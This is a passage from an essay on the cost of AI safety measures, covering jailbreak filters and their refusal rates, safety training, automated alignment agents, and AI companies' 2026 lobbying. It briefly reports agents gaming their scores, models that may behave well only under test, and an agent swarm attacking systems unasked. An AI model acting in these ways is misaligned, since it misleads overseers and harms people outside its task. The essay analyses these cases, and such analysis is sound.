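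The training that made InstructGPT safer also made it more useful. People preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, because the original hadn't been trained to follow their instructions. OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to do this work even if nobody there had worried about safety.

The reference entry *Alignment tax* summarises two ways of dealing with the tax that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished in a 2020 talk. Developers and governments can become willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it. Researchers can do this by advancing the kinds of AI that are already easier to align, or by finding ways to align the kinds that developers already use. The American Clean Air Act of 1970 made every carmaker pay to cut emissions, and engineers reduced the cost by improving the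 catalytic converter.

### Filters against misuse

Some of the best measurements concern filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed filters called Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its researchers write a list of allowed and forbidden topics, have a language model produce examples of both, and use these to train smaller models that monitor each conversation.

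An early prototype of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers was hard to fool but refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on the company's website. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported an improved version that stopped more than 95 per cent of test jailbreaks, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. This version added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's post announcing the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that this rise was not statistically significant.

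*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic made the filters cheaper to run. The older design checked questions and answers separately, so attackers could disguise an answer by, for example, calling a dangerous chemical a food flavouring. Anthropic replaced the two filters with one that read both sides of the conversation, which worked better but cost 50% more to run. It then added a small filter in front, so that the expensive one read only suspicious conversations.

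Computation fell most when the small filter was replaced with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. For one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each token (roughly a word), while even a small separate filter needs about 8 billion. The probe passed about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the more computationally intensive filter.

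| Design | Computing cost compared with the older filters | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One filter for both sides | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then expensive filter | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive filter | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final overhead of roughly 1 per cent when the filters are used with Claude Opus 4. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5 per cent of 23.7 per cent is about 0.8 per cent. The same filters would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a smaller model.

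The drop in refusals is less impressive than the 87 per cent Anthropic reports. That figure compares the new refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the older filters' rise of 0.38 percentage points. But Cunningham and colleagues measured the older filters' refusal rate on real traffic as 0.073 per cent, and compared with that rate the drop is about a third. The final design also refuses slightly more often than the two before it.

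These averages understate the effect on some users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions, so the safeguards may inconvenience a chemist much more than someone who wants help with a cover letter.

The new filters also seem harder to beat. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. They would have found three or four at the older filters' rate, so the difference could partly be luck. No tester found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all the forbidden questions, but one participant in a public test of the 2025 version did.

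### Ability lost in safety training

Filters leave the model unchanged, but safety training can make it worse at other things. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They trained an open model to refuse harmful requests, using one of two sets of about 1,000 examples. The SafeChain examples contain long reasoning before the response, while the DirectRefusal examples contain one short, fixed thought and then a refusal.

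| Version of the model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The safest version's performance fell by 30.9 percentage points, more than reasoning training had added. Yet the safety training took ten minutes on eight graphics processors. Because the development tax was small and the performance tax large, a single figure for "the cost of safety" would have been misleading.

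These numbers probably overstate how much accuracy leading developers lose by making their models safer, because Huang and colleagues used small models and a simple recipe. The results also varied between models. With another open model, SafeChain reduced accuracy on a science test by only 1 point, but it also improved safety less, cutting harmful answers from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. The measure of harm was also broad. Huang and colleagues give a question asking for a Spanish swear word as an example of a harmful request, and training a model to refuse it does not make the model less likely to cause a catastrophe.

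Other researchers have tried to make models safer with less loss of ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier methods, such as merging several versions of a model, reduced the loss to a slight one. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists newer attempts, including one that freezes the parts of the model most important for reasoning and trains the rest for safety.

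*SAVeR$^2$* (November 2026) describes a method that first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects moderately difficult examples, and finally rewards answers that meet checkable criteria. It aims to improve safety without any loss of general ability. So researchers were still working to eliminate this loss in late 2026, though by then it was often already small.

### Costs that are still high or unknown

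A filter protects a model only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who steals the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the filter. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recommends strong information security to keep reckless actors from doing this. The cost depends on whom the developer is trying to keep out, since an intelligence service is much harder to stop than an ordinary criminal. Security also slows researchers down by making the model harder to access, and measurements of computing overhead would not include that delay.

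Delay can be expensive too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. Such a delay costs a company whatever it would have earned in that time, plus whatever it loses from any lasting advantage its rivals gain. Neither loss appears in its accounts.

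Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, tries to measure delay and computing on the same scale. In Gan's model, a developer starts with 50 per cent of its computing in research on more capable systems, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent in serving customers. It can take extra computing for safety from its customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which delays better models. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but also means spending longer at each dangerous level.

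In Gan's main scenario, customers give up 11.5 per cent of the service they would have received over 18 months of rapid progress, and the developer uses the freed computing for safety early on. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent with a lower starting estimate of the danger. Gan derives these figures from assumed risks and does not present them as forecasts. In both versions, the loss of service is substantial and more than half of the risk remains.

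The cost of reliably aligning much more capable systems is even harder to estimate. Today's methods depend on people judging whether a model's answers are good. Leike expects these methods to fail once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, and hopes other AI systems can help with the judging. Finding a method that worked at every level of capability would be a one-off cost, but no one can estimate that cost because no such method exists yet.

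### AI agents that do alignment research

Having AI systems do the research is one way to reduce the development tax. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this on ten known problems, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model in runs of about half an hour. The agents could see one another's results. A separate program scored every method and rejected any that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

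The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on tests the agents had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to work on seven of these problems. Each was asked to spend up to eight hours devising a method for one problem. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each researcher earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $130, plus the cost of the graphics processors, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours. The agents had an advantage because they could test and revise about 150 methods per problem, while the researchers had to submit their ideas untested. Even so, this is a large fall in the cost of staff time.

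Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten problems, close to the 72 per cent that the released model scored after Anthropic's full alignment training.

None of this is a cheap remedy for catastrophic misalignment, in which a capable system pursues goals its developer never intended and people lose control of it. The agents work by improving a score, and there may be no score for the worst failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, which makes each trial slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore progress more slowly than capability,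 where feedback is easier to get.

A good score can also be misleading. People cannot write a reliable test for work they cannot judge to be correct or incorrect, and a capable model might recognise a test and behave well only during it. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Fixing a problem that can be measured may also make another one worse, as carmakers found in 1966 when the adjustments that reduced hydrocarbons increased nitrogen oxides. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive further large-scale training on other tasks.

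### When computing gets cheaper

The price of computing keeps falling, but that doesn't lower every alignment tax. Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on running a model, and a safeguard needs 20 per cent more computing, which costs another $2 million. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, the model costs $1 million to run and the safeguard $200,000. The tax is still 20 per cent, so a rival who skips the safeguard keeps the same proportional advantage. If the developer responds by using ten times as much computing, the safeguard's dollar cost also returns to $2 million.

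Researchers redesigned Anthropic's filters, which reduced the percentage they add to the computing bill. Cheaper computing would not have reduced that percentage, and it can make other safety costs larger relative to the bill. A safety team that costs $2 million a year adds 20 per cent to a $10 million computing bill but 200 per cent to a $1 million one.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask how the price of computing affects what competing developers spend on safety. Each developer in their model buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. More performance gives a developer a better chance of winning the race, while more safety makes a disaster less likely. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss. The two equations are:

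p = B × P^β

s = A × S^α ÷ p^θ

P and S are the amounts of computing used for performance and safety, p is the performance achieved, and s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. The exponents β and α determine how quickly extra computing improves performance and safety, respectively, and A and B measure how productive the computing is. The exponent θ determines how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises.

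When the developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer responds to cheaper computing by using ten times as much for each purpose. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by about 1.8, which would raise a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one to about 94 per cent. If θ is 1.5, the odds are multiplied by about 0.56, and the same 90 per cent chance would fall to about 83 per cent.

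The result depends on the strong assumptions that computing is the only input, that each developer chooses once and knows its rivals' circumstances, and that nobody can enter or leave the race. Jensen and colleagues had some evidence for the assumed link between computing and performance but much less for the one between computing and safety. They found their results by calculating examples, because the equations have no neat general solution. The plain-language summary *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* concludes that changing the price of computing is not an especially promising policy, and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

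In the model, Jensen and colleagues describe a developer as safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive, because a developer that believes safety is cheap thinks it needs to spend less to prevent a disaster. Good news about the cost of safeguards could therefore make a developer complacent, especially if the news is exaggerated.

### Spending the gain on capability

People sometimes respond to a safer product by using it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. An AI developer with better safeguards could similarly release a more capable model than it would have dared to release without them.

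A safeguard can increase the total danger if a developer responds by building a more capable system, as an invented example shows. Suppose each unit of capability is worth 10 to the developer, and the developer's expected loss from accidents is h times the square of capability. The developer's best choice is then a capability of 5/h. If h is 1, it chooses 5 and expects to lose 25. If a new safeguard halves h, making every level of capability half as dangerous, it chooses 10 and expects to lose 50. But if customers had no use for capability above 6, the developer would stop there, and the safeguard would reduce its expected loss from 25 to 18. Whether the safeguard reduces expected losses therefore depends largely on how much more capability is worth having.

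Anthropic's safety framework allows it to release more capable models if safeguards reduce the risks to an acceptable level. In 2025 Anthropic said it hoped its filters would do this for models able to give significant help with weapons. A cheaper filter could therefore speed up a release even if the company's official finding about the danger stayed the same. Whether that counts as harmful risk compensation depends on how well the filter works and how dangerous the new model is in other ways.

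Guest and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call the "dangerous valley". A developer bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so a system can become safe enough for the developer to release before it is safe enough for everyone else. Suppose releasing a system is worth 10 to the developer and 30 to society as a whole, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for the developer and 1,000 for society. The developer will release the system once the risk falls below 10 per cent, but society gains only if the risk is below 3 per cent. Reducing the risk from 20 to 5 per cent then makes society worse off, because the developer releases a system it would otherwise have held back. Guest and colleagues still think alignment work is extremely valuable. They suggest that a regulator with the power to block releases could prevent this outcome.

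Developers may also ignore a cheap safeguard. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a developer who is concerned about the risks but in a hurry will choose the safeguards that reduce risk most for their cost, so making a technique cheaper leads to more safety. A developer under pressure from regulators, staff or the public will choose whatever satisfies them. It may pass over a cheap and effective technique that nobody has asked for and pay for an expensive one that reassures people.

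### A high tax on a few tasks

Even an expensive safeguard can be affordable if a developer uses it only where a mistake could be catastrophic. If a safeguard multiplies the cost of a task by m, and a share f of the computing normally goes to tasks that need it, the overall tax is:

tax = f × (m − 1)

A safeguard that makes work 100 times as expensive adds about 10 per cent to the total cost if it covers 0.1 per cent of the work, and nearly doubles the total if it covers 1 per cent. Leike makes a similar argument about using AI for alignment research. If that research would normally cost 1 per cent as much as developing a new model, adding 1,000 per cent to its cost raises it to only 11 per cent. The research also doesn't have to compete for customers, so Leike thinks making it 10 or even 100 times as expensive could be acceptable.

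Anthropic's filters already work this way, since the expensive one checks only about a twentieth of the traffic. But finding the risky cases can be the costly part. In the version without a probe, the small filter that screened everything accounted for about 77 per cent of the system's cost. Risky cases may also be harder to find when the danger is misalignment rather than misuse. A user's request usually contains a clue to misuse, but a misaligned system might do its damage during a task that looks routine. If nothing flags that task, the expensive safeguard won't be used on it.

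The riskiest work may not be a small share of a developer's computing. According to Gan, one leading developer's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing went on something other than serving paying customers. If the greatest danger lies in training and testing new models, a safeguard that made all of that work even twice as expensive, let alone 100 times, would add a great deal to the developer's costs.

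## What AI developers say about catastrophic risk, and what they lobby for

In 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies warned that AI could cause human extinction, even though nobody knew of a way, at any price, to control a system much more capable than people. In the earlier disputes over ozone, acid rain and vehicle emissions, companies usually said little about the danger until they had a remedy to sell or install.

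In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, published a one-sentence warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement posted at the time, noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but none from Meta.

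So an industry can acknowledge a hazard even when it has no cheap remedy. But this acknowledgement committed its signers to little. The sentence was about AI in general, so each executive could sign it while thinking mainly of other companies' systems, and it did not endorse any particular law. In terms of the earlier rule, B > pC, signing would have raised the chance of costly regulation only slightly.

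AI companies may also gain more from warning about their products than chemical companies could. A model that can break into a bank's computers can probably do a lot of valuable work too, so warning about the danger also advertises the product. Warnings about CFCs didn't have this effect, because a CFC that destroyed more ozone was no better at cooling a refrigerator. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit oneself).

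### What the companies say now

By 2026 some executives were describing the danger in more detail and saying that it included their own products. In June Amodei wrote that the latest models posed real risks to cybersecurity, that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting autonomously might come not long after.

In September Amodei called on developers to slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet. Similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic, so he was acknowledging a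 problem with his own company's systems as well as a rival's.

Amodei also said that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could not have learned much about those problems in the extra time. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei's position changed partly because delay had become more useful, not because it had become cheaper. Amodei wanted developers to slow down together, which would reduce the cost to each company because none would lose its commercial advantage.

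Altman responded within days. He warned against losing control of powerful systems and concentrating power in a few hands, and supported independent auditors and shared standards, Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI also pledged to slow down and paused training of its most capable models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

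OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed on 30 November, went further. It proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman said they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They thought even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond control if people could not understand it.

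The limits OpenAI proposed could loosen as confidence in alignment and security grew. Better safeguards would then lead the company to support weaker restrictions, even if it still described the danger the same way. This is almost the reverse of AE Studio's hope that cheaper alignment would make safety rules easier to pass.

A 2025 Google DeepMind paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence listed the permanent destruction of humanity among the harms to prevent. Meta and xAI both published safety frameworks that year, which are policies that state which AI capabilities count as dangerous and which safeguards each level of capability requires. Both frameworks covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's also covered loss of control over AI. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

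Zuckerberg and Musk stood beside President Donald Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026, the day leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on the safety of the most capable models. By then hardly any large developer publicly denied that AI could be very dangerous, so the differences between companies showed up mainly in their lobbying.

### State laws, the European code and campaign money

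California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate such risks. The governor vetoed it in September.

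The next year, the European Union published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with its AI Act. The table lists the companies' responses to both alongside the 2023 statement.

| Company | Signed the 2023 statement | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive | Cautiously favourable | Signed |
| OpenAI | Chief executive | Opposed | Signed |
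| Google DeepMind | Chief executive | Google objected | Google signed |
| Meta | No executive | Objected | Refused to sign |
| xAI | Two co-founders | Musk supported it | Signed the safety chapter only |

Signing the 2023 statement poorly predicted whether a company would support SB 1047. OpenAI and Google had both acknowledged a risk of extinction, but a year later they argued against the bill, which was meant to reduce catastrophic risk. OpenAI's argument for federal rules suggests that a company could consistently believe in the danger and dislike the bill.

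The cost of safeguards helps explain Meta's position. At the time, it was giving away the weights of its main models, so it could not filter or shut down the copies that other people ran. The same safety requirement could therefore cost Meta far more than it would cost a company that kept its weights private.

Cost does not explain the split between Anthropic and OpenAI so easily, because they sold access to similar models in similar ways. The companies' origins may also help explain it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they felt its leadership was not taking such issues seriously enough. People who quit over safety would probably accept more regulation than those who stayed. Anthropic had also built its reputation on caution, so opposing the bill outright might have put off some of its staff and customers.

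Musk's support could have come from sincere fear or from rivalry. He had warned about AI for years, but he was also suing OpenAI, which he had co-founded and which xAI was trying to catch.

In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed another California bill, SB 53, which became law later that month. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI had asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they met federal or European requirements. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Leading developers already published frameworks, so complying would cost them fairly little. Supporting SB 53 is therefore weaker evidence of concern about catastrophe than supporting SB 1047.

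The division is sharper in campaign spending. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state-by-state AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

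Brockman helped fund a campaign against the author of an AI safety law about a year before signing OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted national limits and opposed state ones all along. Donations show which rules a donor expects to like, but a committee with many donors may fight for things some of them do not care about.

### Lobbying Congress

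In June 2026, US Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft law on advanced AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers. Trahan and Obernolte introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

The companies disagreed about what Congress should do even after their chief executives had called for a slowdown. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* on 14 September that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical of the talks, which critics said might let the industry police itself. The next day OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, backed the part of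 the FRONTIER Act that would require independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company had never before supported a federal audit requirement.

One standard for judging these proposals is a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation and other safety and consumer groups sent to the Senate (ARI, 2026). They asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards, require independent audits, and leave strong state laws in place.

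A month later Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It fell well short of that standard, as Hashim (2026) describes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Outside evaluators would assess developers for catastrophic risk, but anyone could certify themselves as an evaluator. A legal expert whom Hashim quotes expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

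The department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a dangerous model, and the court would give no special weight to the judgement of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also have overridden SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year before.

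By early December, members of Congress had put forward three proposals of their own. The table compares them with Anthropic's draft, using Hashim's account for the draft and Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) for the three proposals.

| Proposal | Who would assess models | How the government could stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft, October | Self-certified outside evaluators | By winning a court order | Overridden if they govern frontier AI |
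| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | By blocking it | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | By refusing approval for release | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | By blocking its release | Kept |

Hashim criticizes the draft but says it has good provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as "on the defensive".

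Anthropic, the company that warned most about AI, had proposed a bill that would make it hard for the government to act on those warnings. Hashim thinks the company feared how the Trump administration, which had already targeted it, might use stronger powers, and he does not attribute the proposal to doubt about the risk. If so, the danger Anthropic saw in stronger rules came mostly from the people who would enforce them. Cheaper filters or alignment training would not reduce that danger, so they would not make the company more willing to accept a regulator with real power.

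Anthropic's public position changed again in November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace of progress. No safeguard had become much cheaper since October. The criticism of the draft may have contributed to the change, although Amodei had already called for embedded evaluators and slower progress in September.

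Of the three proposals in Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to these principles. It would put government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues do not report any developer's position on it. An endorsement would be informative, because the bill would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and that liability could be expensive.

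### What staff believe

Employees' actions are some evidence of what they privately believe. In July 2026 more than 1,000 people working at frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. Reece (2026) quotes the letter's claim that society "may need the option to buy time", and lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the signatories' employers.

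Before Amodei called for a slowdown in September, these employees were already asking for the means to slow AI research. The letter doesn't show how common serious concern was among staff, because the people who worried most were the most likely to sign. The request was also mild, since someone who thought a disaster very unlikely could still want the option of slowing down.

Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, stayed at the company. Hubinger personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, but considered current models low-risk. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported both cases that month. By early October David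 Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

These are only three people, but their choices suggest that insiders who agree about the hazard can still disagree about the company. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that Anthropic can make the whole industry safer by showing that careful practices work. For example, a company known for a safety measure attracts recruits, and its competitors then copy the measure. An employee who accepts this argument can believe both that AI may kill everyone and that their own work reduces the danger.

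Developers may hold that belief because it is comfortable and profitable. In Akerlof and Dickens's model, workers avoid an unpleasant thought by denying the hazard. An AI researcher can accept the hazard and still avoid the unpleasant thought by overestimating how much their own employer's safeguards help. Cheaper safeguards could encourage this without changing anyone's estimate of how dangerous AI is in general. The belief may also be correct. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, which is consistent with sincere concern but does not show that the strategy works.

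In October Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who signed the 2023 statement, urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. The more who leave, the harder later staff surveys will be to interpret.

### Risk talk as a business strategy

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues that AI companies draw attention to distant dangers like extinction so that politicians will worry less about present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril contrasts this with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by asking for more research. Even the nuclear industry, which knows a lot about catastrophic risk, always played down its own risks.

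In the earlier rule, this makes p negative. Suppose warnings about extinction reduce the chance of a regulation on present harms by 10 percentage points, and the regulation would cost a company 20. The company then gains 2 by issuing the warning, even if nobody trusts it more as a result. A cheaper remedy for those present harms would weaken this motive, so the company might talk about extinction less.

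Kayser-Bril's evidence is mainly a sequence of events. In March 2023, Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives observed one. In 2021, European officials had not listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. By September 2023, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the language of the extinction statement and praising American companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

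The sequence is suggestive, but it does not show what the executives intended. Kayser-Bril thinks they probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it, without any secret plan. Other events fit less well with a motive of weakening regulation. The final AI Act contains duties for the most capable general-purpose models that the Commission's 2021 proposal lacked, so the new concern about large-scale risks also brought the industry new obligations. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, when there was no AI Act to weaken. By December 2026, members of Congress who took the warnings seriously wanted to let the government block new models.

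Senator Adam Schiff, who later introduced the MONITOR Act, had been hearing about an existential threat "for years". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff welcomed the big companies' calls for regulation but wanted the requirements written into law. Even if the warnings were meant to prevent legislation, they encouraged him to support it.

AI developers may also have a commercial motive for wanting a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown might help the leader stay ahead. That would not explain as well why Altman and Musk also responded favourably, unless they thought they could use the time to catch up. Karpf's objection does not depend on Amodei being insincere, because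 a sincere executive may still be a poor choice to decide how fast the industry should go.

It is hard to tell whether a company is speaking out of sincere concern or commercial interest when both would lead it to say the same thing. The two motives lead to different positions when a specific rule would be expensive for the company, which is why Anthropic's draft bill damaged its reputation so much. It would be equally informative about a company's motives if it kept warning about extinction after the warnings had begun to drive customers away.

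### People who doubt the risk is large

Some people play down catastrophic AI risk because they think the arguments for it are weak. Yann LeCun, then the head of Meta's AI research, did not sign the 2023 statement, although Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award with him, did. LeCun's opinion suited Meta, but he may still have been sincere.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are academic computer scientists, so their views are easier to separate from a developer's interests. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe what they consider the median outcome, though they accept that they could be wrong. They expect AI to resemble earlier technologies and believe that people can keep control of it. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan estimates that AI's transformative effects will take decades, and concludes that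 on catastrophic risks "we have work to do but we're on track".

They also object to basing policy on estimates of the chance of catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of earlier fires, but no comparable records exist for human extinction by AI. The objection applies equally to Hubinger's 10 per cent and to a reassuring 0.1 per cent. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises their alternative, which is to fund research that reduces the uncertainty, monitor risks, and make society more resilient with measures that would help however AI develops.

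Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They developed this case in a later essay, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) quotes. The strength of their argument about the speed of AI's effects doesn't depend on what the remedy costs, though someone might suspect solution aversion because they both dislike the proposed remedy and doubt the problem.

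Other writers dispute that argument. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* challenges six of the essay's theses, including the claims that society will adopt advanced AI slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can contain the risks by controlling AI systems without aligning them. *AI is not normal technology* adds that some of the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already proved false or soon will, and calls biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk. The rapid progress of 2026 also counts against a strict speed limit on capabilities. It counts less clearly against slow adoption, because a company can take years to reorganise its work around a tool it already has.

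A cheaper safeguard might change which AI policies a sceptic supports, but it should not change the sceptic's estimate of the risk, although new evidence about AI systems could. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 and a safeguard would prevent it completely. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5 per cent should refuse to pay 20 for the safeguard but agree to pay 2, while someone who puts it at 10 per cent should pay either price. At a price of 2, both would vote for a rule requiring the safeguard, even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of twenty.

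## Whether developers' formal risk findings have followed cheaper safeguards

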